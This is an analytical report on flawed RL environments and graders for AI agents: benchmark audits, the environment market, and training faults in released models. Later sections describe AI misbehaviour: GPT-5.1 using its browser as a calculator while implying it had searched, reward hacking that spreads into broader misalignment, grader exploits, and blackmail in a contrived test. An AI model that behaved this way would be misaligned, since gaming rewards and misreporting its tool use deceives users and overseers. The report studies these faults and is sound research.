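Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours, about two hours per task, examining the 200 tasks that the last round of audits had flagged. They could add a missing requirement to an instruction, but they never changed a test to match an instruction. If a test was at fault, they usually removed the task. For each rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch wrote a solution from the text alone. The team accepted the new wording only if that solution passed. This checks whether a person can work out from the instruction what the tests require, which the gold-patch check can't do.

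One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. Agents reported an application as "Sample.app", as the instruction seemed to require, but the test expected "Sample", so no agent had passed. After the instruction was revised to exclude the ".app" ending, all five systems that the team tried passed.

Models with internet access could also copy the published fix. One leading model did so from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it passed, and with GitHub blocked it passed only 237 of those. On the repaired benchmark, with network access blocked, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which suggests that much of the benchmark's apparent difficulty had come from flaws in the tasks rather than from the programming.

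### Changes nobody asked for

An agent can do everything the instruction asks and also do something else. Abrich tested whether the graders in two benchmarks, AppWorld and WorkArena, would detect this. AppWorld simulates everyday apps for messages, music and payments. WorkArena has agents fill in forms in ServiceNow, a business software system. Abrich took a correct solution, changed one thing about it, and ran it. A separate program inspected the stored data to confirm what had happened, and then the benchmark's own grader graded the run.

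Both graders rejected nearly all attempts with missing or incorrect work, 252 of 261, and the other nine were harmless because the skipped field already held the right value. The graders were less reliable at catching extra changes. AppWorld's grader accepted a duplicate of the final action in all six tasks built from two templates. In one of these templates, the duplicate sent a coworker a second request for the same payment. WorkArena's grader accepted all 36 forms in which the agent had filled in a field it was not asked to touch.

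These counts aren't defect rates. Abrich designed his changes based on the graders' code, and 48 of the 84 comparisons he planned in WorkArena gave no usable result. In AppWorld, he tried only one kind of extra change.

The faults affect tasks used for training. Three published training methods, including the one in *Explore More, Drift Less*, use a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes the payment tasks. An agent would get full reward whether or not it sent the duplicate request, so training would neither teach it to send duplicates nor correct the habit. In older published runs, agents repeated a payment request in 29 of the 249 attempts that involved one. All 29 attempts failed, and Abrich found no case in which a duplicate had earned undeserved credit. He did not train any agents himself.

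Abrich made a simple repair to AppWorld by adding one check per template that counts the new records. These checks rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct attempts.

### Tools that don't do what they advertise

Agents in these sandboxes often act through tools, which are functions with written descriptions of what they do. Bellibatlu and colleagues turned these descriptions into precise rules and tested the tools against them. They confirmed seven defects across 34 tools from four benchmarks. They had chosen some of the tools because they already knew of a fault, so the count does not show how common defects are. They then checked all 25 tools that change stored data in AgentDojo, an agent security benchmark, and found that at least five did not match their descriptions. One was supposed to remove a cancelled event from the calendar, but the event still appeared.

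The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic health records. When an agent sends a change to a patient's record, the tool returns a success message, but the record doesn't change. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent gets no sign of it, and the grader relies on the success message as evidence. Published success rates on these tasks, which go up to 71%, measure whether the agent sent a well-formed request.

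Replaying reference solutions, as gold-patch checks do, can also miss defects outside programming. In tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line should refuse if the line is suspended, but it adds the data and charges the customer. None of the benchmark's reference solutions uses the tool on a suspended line, so replaying them doesn't expose the defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 cases that did. The grader gave all of them full reward, then failed all of them after the team repaired the tool. They don't know how often an agent would use the tool this way on its own.

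Like the stale cache in the mock sales database, these are defects in the world dynamics.

### Defect rates side by side

The table lists the main audits side by side. One of them, *Veritas* (2026), examined the graders of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark in which each task has its own grading program.

| Collection | Audit | What the audit counted | How it chose them | What it called a defect | Rate |
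|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 tasks | At random | One of three reviewers saw a serious problem | 68.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 tasks | A strong model often failed them | Serious fault in tests or description | 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 tasks | All public tasks, with close review of 286 | Broken, by AI-assisted review or by engineers | 27.4% or 34.1% |
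| SWE-Bench Pro | Dan and colleagues | 731 tasks | All public tasks | The team changed or removed the task | 66% |
| SWE-Gym | Zhang and colleagues | 2,001 tasks | Nearly all usable tasks | The tests reject a reasonable fix | 55% |
| Three training collections | *Arctic-SWE* | 17,861 tasks | Passed the fail-to-pass check | A plausible wrong patch earns full reward | 30% |
| Agents' Last Exam | *Veritas* | 82 tasks | Tasks audited | The grader accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one | 33% |
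| Websites generated by models | *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* | 720 tasks | Sampled after automatic repair | A separate program finds the task impossible | 7.1% |
| Five web and desktop benchmarks | Dong and colleagues, cited by Abrich | 150 failing verdicts | Sampled | The verdict is wrong | 15.3% |
| AgentDojo | Bellibatlu and colleagues | 25 tools | All that change stored data | The tool doesn't match its description | At least 20% |
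| A home-made scorer for SWE-bench | Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | 50 gold patches | The original task sample | The scorer rejects a known-correct patch | 46% |

An average of these rates would be meaningless, most obviously because they count different things. A single bad tool can affect every task that uses it, or none, and the figure of 15.3% of failing verdicts doesn't show how many tasks produced them.

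Selection matters just as much, as the gap between 59.4% of the often-failed tasks and 16.4% of all SWE-bench Verified shows.

Reviews of the same 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks produced different defect rates because they defined defects differently. Dan and colleagues removed 12% of the tasks as beyond repair, and by their standards 66% needed a change or removal. OpenAI's two reviews called 27% and 34% broken.

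The SWE-Gym figure covers only tests that are too strict, while the *Arctic-SWE* figure covers only tests that are too lenient. The two can't be added together, because they come from different collections and a task can have both faults. The rates also rest on different evidence. For SWE-bench, one reviewer's opinion was enough to count a task, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted one only after its tests had rejected a working alternative. They will therefore have missed any fault that none of the alternatives exposed.

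Every audit that covered most of a repository collection, or a random sample of it, found that at least 27% of the tasks were faulty, and nearly all of those tasks came from collections whose builders had used the fail-to-pass check. To rank the collections by quality, one team would have to draw a random sample from each and judge them all by the same definition of a faulty task.

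## The market for environments and the bottleneck claim, 2025–2026

Repository tasks are cheap to build because the code and tests already exist, but most office work doesn't produce such ready-made materials. A lab that wants to train an agent to file expenses or review a company acquisition has to build the environments or buy them, and by 2026 dozens of suppliers were competing to sell them.

### How tool use created the demand

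Language models first learn by predicting text, which the internet supplied in bulk. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out that reinforcement learning has no comparable stock of tasks, so developers have to build most of them from scratch. They also say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came entirely from the later stages of training.

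Labs began with mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. A mathematics task needs only a question and an answer, but a task that involves using tools also needs working tools. Teaching an agent to update customer records, for example, requires a working database, the screens or commands for changing it, believable customers, and a grader that inspects the records afterwards.

Suppliers changed their products accordingly. Mercor started with recruiting software and now supplies experts to AI labs. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a Mercor speaker says its first big project was for "deep research" agents, and that the work has since grown to include imitation apps where agents learn to use everyday software. In September 2025, *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* still described consumer agents as very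 limited and simulated workspaces as one possible remedy.

Labs need new tasks even after a purchase, because tasks become too easy as a model improves. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, and said a lab might drop the task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Hard tasks also need many attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success is only 15% in a GRPO group of eight attempts (1 − 0.98⁸), compared with 73% in a group of 64.

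Jerry Wu, who runs Halluminate, a supplier of financial environments, estimates that his environments must double in complexity every six to eight months, or grow roughly three- to fourfold each year, to remain useful for training the best models. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes one of the company's benchmark tasks, in which the agent has to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal keep changing.

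### What the labs pay

The table adds prices for whole environments and contracts to the price per task given earlier. The dollar figures come from Barber and Denain's interviews, except the price of a website copy, which comes from SemiAnalysis. The yuan figures come from 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on a Chinese business-news site.

| What the buyer gets | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
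| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |
| Record of a user's actions (China) | 1,000–3,000 yuan, or about $150–440 |
| Record of a complete piece of office work (China) | About 10,000 yuan, or $1,500 |

The $300,000 figure comes from one interviewee. The Chinese prices are for recordings of work, which a lab can use without a grader.

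One copy of an app or website can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, and a $20,000 copy of a website adds about $67. But a cheap copy may be worth very little. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that sellers commonly "vibe code" their website copies (have a model write the code with little checking) and that many of the results are too buggy to use.

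Much of the cost of a task is its writer's time. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, $2,000 pays for five hours, in which the lawyer might have to invent a realistic problem, write the expected solution and specify how to score other people's answers.

The extra charge for exclusive rights may only make up for the supplier's lost sales, so it isn't necessarily evidence that labs will pay heavily to keep good environments from their rivals. Shao reports Wu's claim that four of the top five American labs with closed models are paying customers of Halluminate. A supplier that could sell the same environment to four or five labs would need to charge four or five times the price to earn as much from one exclusive sale.

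Buyers also lose money to fraud. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), another report on the Chinese site, describes a 5 million yuan data order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price per item had fallen to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was careful work and the rest was padding, so a buyer who inspected only the beginning would have missed the problem.

Large Chinese buyers have responded with ablation tests, which check each supplier's data separately to see whether it improves a model. They permanently drop suppliers whose data is poor. This is a much better test than checking that a gold patch passes, because it measures the improvement the buyer wants. But a lab that has found a good supplier has little reason to tell its competitors.

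### Many small sellers and a few large buyers

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing also sell environments. Their main advantage is that they can staff a large project quickly.

The labs buy environments in different ways. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers and is often a new company's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants enough competition to make environments a cheap commodity, with investors covering part of the suppliers' costs. If that works, market prices will be lower than what environments cost to make. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. It has bought copies of hundreds of websites. At $20,000 each, 200 copies would cost $4 million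 and 900 would cost $18 million. Google has less need for copies because it already owns widely used office software.

Some buyers are also becoming producers. OpenAI is building its own team of human data workers, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house. By doing so, labs save the supplier's margin and avoid revealing what they plan to train.

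Even a small supplier can earn a lot. Halluminate has nine employees, and Wu says it is profitable, with annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures. If that means about $50 million, revenue per employee is more than $5 million, although the company also relies on a network of outside experts.

Mercor is much larger. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, and paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The Information found these figures in a financial document, and 茄子 (2026) relays them in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*. They cover all of Mercor's training data and evaluation work, so they don't show how much labs spend on environments. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a maker of simulated workplaces, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*.

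### One billion dollars beside the compute bill

The best-known spending figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. Actual spending may have been quite different. Barber and Denain compared the figure with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, and concluded that spending on compute would still far exceed spending on environments.

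Newer figures make the difference larger. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Half of the $1 billion, to match the six-month period, would be 5.6% of that. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At that pace, $1 billion a year would be about 2.5% of its compute and infrastructure spending. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026).

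Estimates for China are hard to reconcile. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. It gives no separate figure for environments. But 虎嗅网 puts China's budget for advanced training data at one to two billion yuan, or roughly $150–300 million. The lower figure may cover a narrower category or leave out foreign purchases.

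At the usual prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, a billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. Buying that many at $2,000 each would cost about $49 million, which a leading lab can easily afford, so price alone doesn't limit the number of tasks a large lab can use.

The small share of spending that goes to environments doesn't show whether they are a bottleneck. A lab may spend little on them because it has enough, or because it can't find more good ones at a reasonable price.

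### How much compute a task uses

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that labs should pay much more for each task. They work at Mechanize, a company that sells environments, and their post ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Their argument rests on an estimate of the computing power that a lab spends on one task over its lifetime:

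$$500{,}000\ \text{tokens} \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{tokens}} \times 64\ \text{attempts} \times 5\ \text{uses} = \$2{,}400$$

Each attempt at the task costs $7.50 in computing, so a group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five research and production runs costs $2,400. According to this argument, a lab that spends that much on computing has little reason to save money by using a poor $100 task.

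The 500,000-token figure was a forecast. Erdil and colleagues estimated that the average was then about 100,000 tokens and expected it to grow fivefold within a year. At 100,000 tokens, the lifetime cost is $480, close to the roughly $500 they considered a sensible minimum price for a task in 2025.

The $15 is the price xAI charged customers for a million tokens from Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the true cost because the lab could have sold the same computing power to customers. This is reasonable if customers want more computing power than the lab has. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, the true cost is only the lower cost of running them.

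Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used much lower figures in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guessed that a long attempt costs between $0.10 and $1 and that a lab makes between 100 and 1,000 attempts at each task. When a reader asked about the difference, Greenblatt replied that labs also train on many smaller tasks, that models don't always write that much, and that customer prices can easily be three times what a lab pays for computing. The table shows how much these assumptions change the estimate.

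| Assumptions | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize, for 2025 | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
| Mechanize, forecast for 2026 | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| The forecast at a third of the token price | $2.50 | 320 | $800 |
| The forecast with two uses instead of five | $7.50 | 128 | $960 |
| Greenblatt's cost with Mechanize's attempts | $0.10–1 | 320 | $32–320 |
| Greenblatt's own range | $0.10–1 | 100–1,000 | $10–1,000 |

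Another reader on Redwood Research's site thought Greenblatt's total was 10 to 100 times too low, because a run might have 100 training steps with 100 attempts each. But those 10,000 attempts are for the whole run, so one task would get all of them only if the run used no other tasks.

The row with two uses is based on a later statement from Mechanize. In the 2026 conversation *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* (Niederman, Yang and Erdil), Erdil says that a typical run uses a task "maybe a couple of times" and therefore spends fairly little compute on each one. His colleague Yang says that labs want to buy very large quantities of cheaper training environments and pay more per task for evaluations, which they rerun on successive versions of a model. In 2025, Erdil and colleagues had predicted that labs would favour quality over quantity within about a year and pay a few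 thousand dollars per task. The prices in Barber and Denain's interviews are also mostly below that prediction.

Even with an agreed compute cost, the argument doesn't say how much a task should cost. Suppose a lab pays $c$ for a task and $C$ for the computing to train on it, and that paying 1% more makes the task $\alpha$% more useful. The total usefulness that a fixed budget can buy is then greatest when

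$$c = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,C$$

The lab should spend as much on the task as on computing if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only a ninth as much if $\alpha$ is 0.1. The formula supports Mechanize's view that task prices should rise with compute costs, but the right price depends heavily on $\alpha$. Greenblatt calls the returns to quality unclear. In the replies, he expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on the compute to train with them, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.09.

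The compute figure also affects whether checking tasks by hand saves money. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* estimates that a check costs about $100 per task. Suppose that 27% of tasks are faulty, the lowest rate in the large repository audits, and that a faulty task wastes all the computing spent on it. The expected waste per task is then $648 if computing costs $2,400 per task, but less than $9 if it costs $32. Checking breaks even when computing costs about $370 per task. This calculation leaves out the harm done when the model learns something false from a wrong reward, which could justify checking even when computing is cheap.

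### Whether environments limit progress

Barber and Denain argue that without varied, well-made tasks, labs could waste much of the extra computing power they put into reinforcement learning. They also cite the researcher Kevin Lu, who considers scaling environments a key challenge for further progress.

The interviewees mostly describe a management problem. One founder calls maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck that people see". Experts are fairly easy to find, but a supplier has to motivate them, stop them from handing the work to a language model, and confirm that each finished task works. Graders need many rounds of revision before agents stop finding ways around them. Another founder said that the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. Founders benefit when buyers believe that good environments are scarce,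 but a researcher at a smaller lab described the same difficulty with contractors.

As models improve, suitable tasks also become harder to write. Niederman and colleagues explain that a year earlier, a supplier could give a model precise instructions and grade it with tests from a public repository, but that such tasks are now too easy for the best models. Their company's newer evaluation gives a model 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld console. The console always produces the same images from the same inputs, so a grader can compare the emulator with a perfect reference. The models generally checked that games started but never played them, and left many bugs that only appear during play. Few office tasks have a perfect reference, so it is harder to build office tasks that reward thorough testing.

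Greenblatt expected better environments to drive a substantial part of AI progress over the next year or two, and he thought it plausible that a company would spend a billion dollars on them. But he disagreed with people who expected a sudden jump once labs replaced their poor environments with good ones. He thought better environments had already contributed much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He also argued that a steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances that each seem enormous to the people working on them, and that progress would slow without the next one.

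He also doubted that labs were neglecting an opportunity. A lab that moves people onto environments takes them off other work that was probably almost as valuable. He thought that even if correcting its mistakes made a lab's computing four times as effective, the gain would equal only about half a year of ordinary progress. He allowed that progress could jump if labs had so far gained little from good environments and these turned out to be a much better investment than anything else, but he saw no public evidence for this.

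Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the two claims. Environments can limit progress at any given moment even if labs steadily improve them, which would produce the steady trend Greenblatt describes. In the replies, he said he forecast low spending because it is hard to increase spending on environments quickly and effectively, while buying more compute is already an industrial process. The interviewees mean much the same thing when they call quality control a bottleneck. Greenblatt's argument weighs against an imminent leap, but it doesn't show that labs have as many good environments as they could use.

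Some people expect models to end the shortage by building environments themselves, and model-written tasks are already far cheaper than those written by experts. A reader of Greenblatt's post asked why he gave this so little weight, since a model that builds its own training environments could speed up its own improvement. Greenblatt expected the help to grow gradually. He guessed that human engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment, so a model would have to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. He expected that in perhaps three years, around September 2028.

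Models have since improved faster than he assumed. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

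Greenblatt had extrapolated the earlier trend to month-long tasks by September 2028. If a working month is 167 hours, his projection implies a doubling every 5.7 months from March 2025, which would have put task length at about 11 hours by November 2026. METR's 27-hour figure is for a 50% success rate, so it doesn't meet his 80% condition for building environments. But at METR's doubling time, even an eightfold shortfall would be made up in about 11 months.

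The speed of progress counts against Greenblatt's forecast that the trend would probably continue at its existing pace. It also rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck claim, in which a shortage of good environments brings progress nearly to a halt. It doesn't show what caused the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, as You reports, while labs were also improving their environments and training methods. A shortage of good environments may still have slowed progress, or the quality of environments may have made little difference.

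METR measures its horizon on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to turn into training environments. Models are therefore likely to look best on the work that labs can most easily train them to do. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gains extend beyond easily checked work.

### Whether "underrated" still fits

The word "underrated" is hard to apply to environment engineering in the market of 2026, though it was fair in 2020, when Gym had no maintainer. Scale AI, a large data company, wrote in February that nearly half of its new data projects for training involved reinforcement-learning environments, according to Shao. Deeptune raised $43 million in March, four months before Mercor agreed to buy it. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July from investors including insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs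 raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, took part in a $16 million investment in Plato, which builds simulated jobs, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Investors can misjudge what a product is worth, and not all the money spent on environments goes into making them good. "Bottleneck" still describes quality control better than environments as a whole. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese labs have only recently started to calculate the return on the data they buy, and that they had been paying up to 10,000 yuan for a single record without measuring whether it improved the model.

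## Training faults that showed up in released models, 2025–2026

Labs rarely say which of their training tasks were faulty, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour came from a bad environment. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a few exceptions. Anthropic traced one behaviour to wrong answer keys, and OpenAI traced another to a badly designed reward. Other disclosures describe a behaviour in detail, but with no link to a training fault or only an inferred one.

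### A wrong answer key

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model working out the area of a triangle during training. The model's algebra led to −½S = −12, so the area S was 24 cm². It then wrote 48, flagged the mistake, worked out 24 again and wrote 48 again. After several more rounds, it wrote that a demon had possessed it. Its final answer was 48, directly below a line of working that gave 24.

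In one case of what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", the correct answer was 24, but the label that determined the reward was wrong, so training had rewarded the model more for answering 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, but it doesn't say that wrong labels caused every case or how many labels were wrong.

A wrong label makes the grader mark every correct attempt wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 24 but the label is 48, and seven of eight attempts reach 24 while one reaches 48 by mistake. Under GRPO, the mistaken attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38. Anthropic doesn't name its algorithm, but any method that reinforces rewarded answers would push in the same direction. Because correct algebra lowers the reward on this problem, the model can do well only by memorizing 48 as its answer.

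Anthropic found signs of such a memorised answer inside the model. Its researchers used an attribution graph, which traces an output back through the internal activity that contributed to it. The graph linked the "48" to a pattern of activity that promotes writing "48". This pattern was already active as the model read the problem statement, before it did any algebra. Another tool, which translates internal activity into text, produced a description of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. The analysis covers only one transcript, but it is consistent with what Anthropic knew about the label.

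Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. It had seen similar behaviour while training the previous model, Opus 4.5. Thrashing might help a lab find bad labels, because it marks problems where the model's working leads to a different answer from the key. Those labels would be harder to find if the model had learned to give the key's wrong answer without comment.

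The system card also reports that a pattern of activity linked to panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of training episodes. The same pattern was active in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress, so this figure doesn't estimate how often thrashing occurred. When Anthropic reviewed the training data, it also found a tendency to avoid tasks that need a lot of manual counting, but it doesn't connect this to a fault in any environment.

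### The goblins

The wrong label taught the model a wrong answer to one problem, but a grader that consistently favours some feature of the text can affect many more answers, because the model can add that feature to almost any of them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model. For one of them, Nerdy, OpenAI prompted the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage that style, but the reward unintentionally gave particularly high scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures.

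OpenAI first noticed the result in November 2025. Users had complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

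The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI checked which responses mentioned goblins. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses did.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Since the comparison holds the task constant, this is good evidence about the source of the words. But the replies with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the words themselves raised the score.

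Even a slight preference for replies that mention goblins could have been enough. Suppose eight replies to the same question are equally good, but the four that mention a goblin score 0.75 and the others 0.70. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group's mean by the standard deviation, which is 0.025 here, so the goblin replies get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The advantages would be the same if the preference were a hundredth as large. Real replies differ in many other ways, which dilutes the effect. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used.

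How the goblin mentions spread is less certain. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. That is plausible, but some other cause could have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would test this directly by showing whether mentions still rose without the prompt, but OpenAI reports no such test.

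OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Labs often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers. If some of the rewarded outputs contain a verbal tic, the next round of training makes the model produce it more often. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

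In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy setting but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid the subject. The public learned of this instruction when OpenAI posted Codex's prompt on GitHub. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

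Correcting a grader doesn't correct the models already trained with it or the data those models have generated. Filtering the data may not be enough either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examined three unwanted traits in Google's Gemini: expressing negative emotion, getting confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing fine-tuning examples that showed an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly poorly.

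The main cause of date confusion and blackmail was the "teacher", the model that wrote the training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts from the data did not. A filter can find the word "goblin" much more easily than a mood, so OpenAI's filter may have worked better than these deletions.

### A browser used as a calculator

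GPT-5.1 had another new habit of using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this calculator hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI's system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists what appears to be the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and classes it as deceptive.

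Williams and colleagues measure the behaviour but don't say what caused it. The model could have learned it from a grader that rewarded using the browser without checking what it was for, since simple arithmetic is an easy way to make a tool call succeed.

The behaviour is rare but has persisted. In real ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 misreported or invented tool results more often, in 206.8 of every 100,000 responses. These counts depend on how a separate language model classified the responses after reading the conversations and GPT's reasoning. They exclude business accounts, Codex and users who don't let OpenAI use their data.

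A habit this rare can easily escape an ordinary test. In 1,000 randomly chosen conversations with GPT-5.4, the chance of seeing it even once is about 30% (1 − 0.999648¹⁰⁰⁰). Williams and colleagues therefore tried simulating a release on a large scale:

1. They take real conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
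3. An automated auditor searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model counts how often each known kind occurs, which gives a forecast for the release.

They tried this retrospectively on GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the launch. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period they studied, so they had only this one case and couldn't measure how often the method would miss such misbehaviour.

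The team forecast that the habit would occur at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4, which was about 21 times too low and the largest error among the 20 behaviours it tracked. The team mostly blames differences between its simulation and the real product, and suspects the main one was the software that generated the responses, which it has since changed. Habitat had a similar problem when its robots slid along walls. A small difference between a test environment and the real one can cause large errors in predicting behaviour that depends on that difference.

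### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

If a model that learned to cheat in a faulty coding environment also became less trustworthy elsewhere, that would matter much more than the goblins, which are mostly harmless. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

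One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes two such prompts. Both warn that some training environments may be vulnerable and list examples of exploits. One also asks the model to use any exploit it can, because this will help the developers understand their environments, and calls doing so "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

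An inoculation prompt leaves the defect in place and is meant to limit what the model learns from it. The model still earns reward for the exploit and still learns it. But it is now following instructions, so the reward no longer favours acting against the developers' wishes.

Inoculation is less dependable than repairing the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. Such a model could pass a safety test that uses ordinary prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* found that inoculating models by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents instead did not prevent the misalignment. If faulty graders can make a model less trustworthy in general, labs have a reason to pay for better ones even where the faults do little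 damage to its skills.

### Whether models learn to follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied what they call reward-seeking, the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is more specific than exploiting a faulty reward, which an agent can do without any concept of a grader, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

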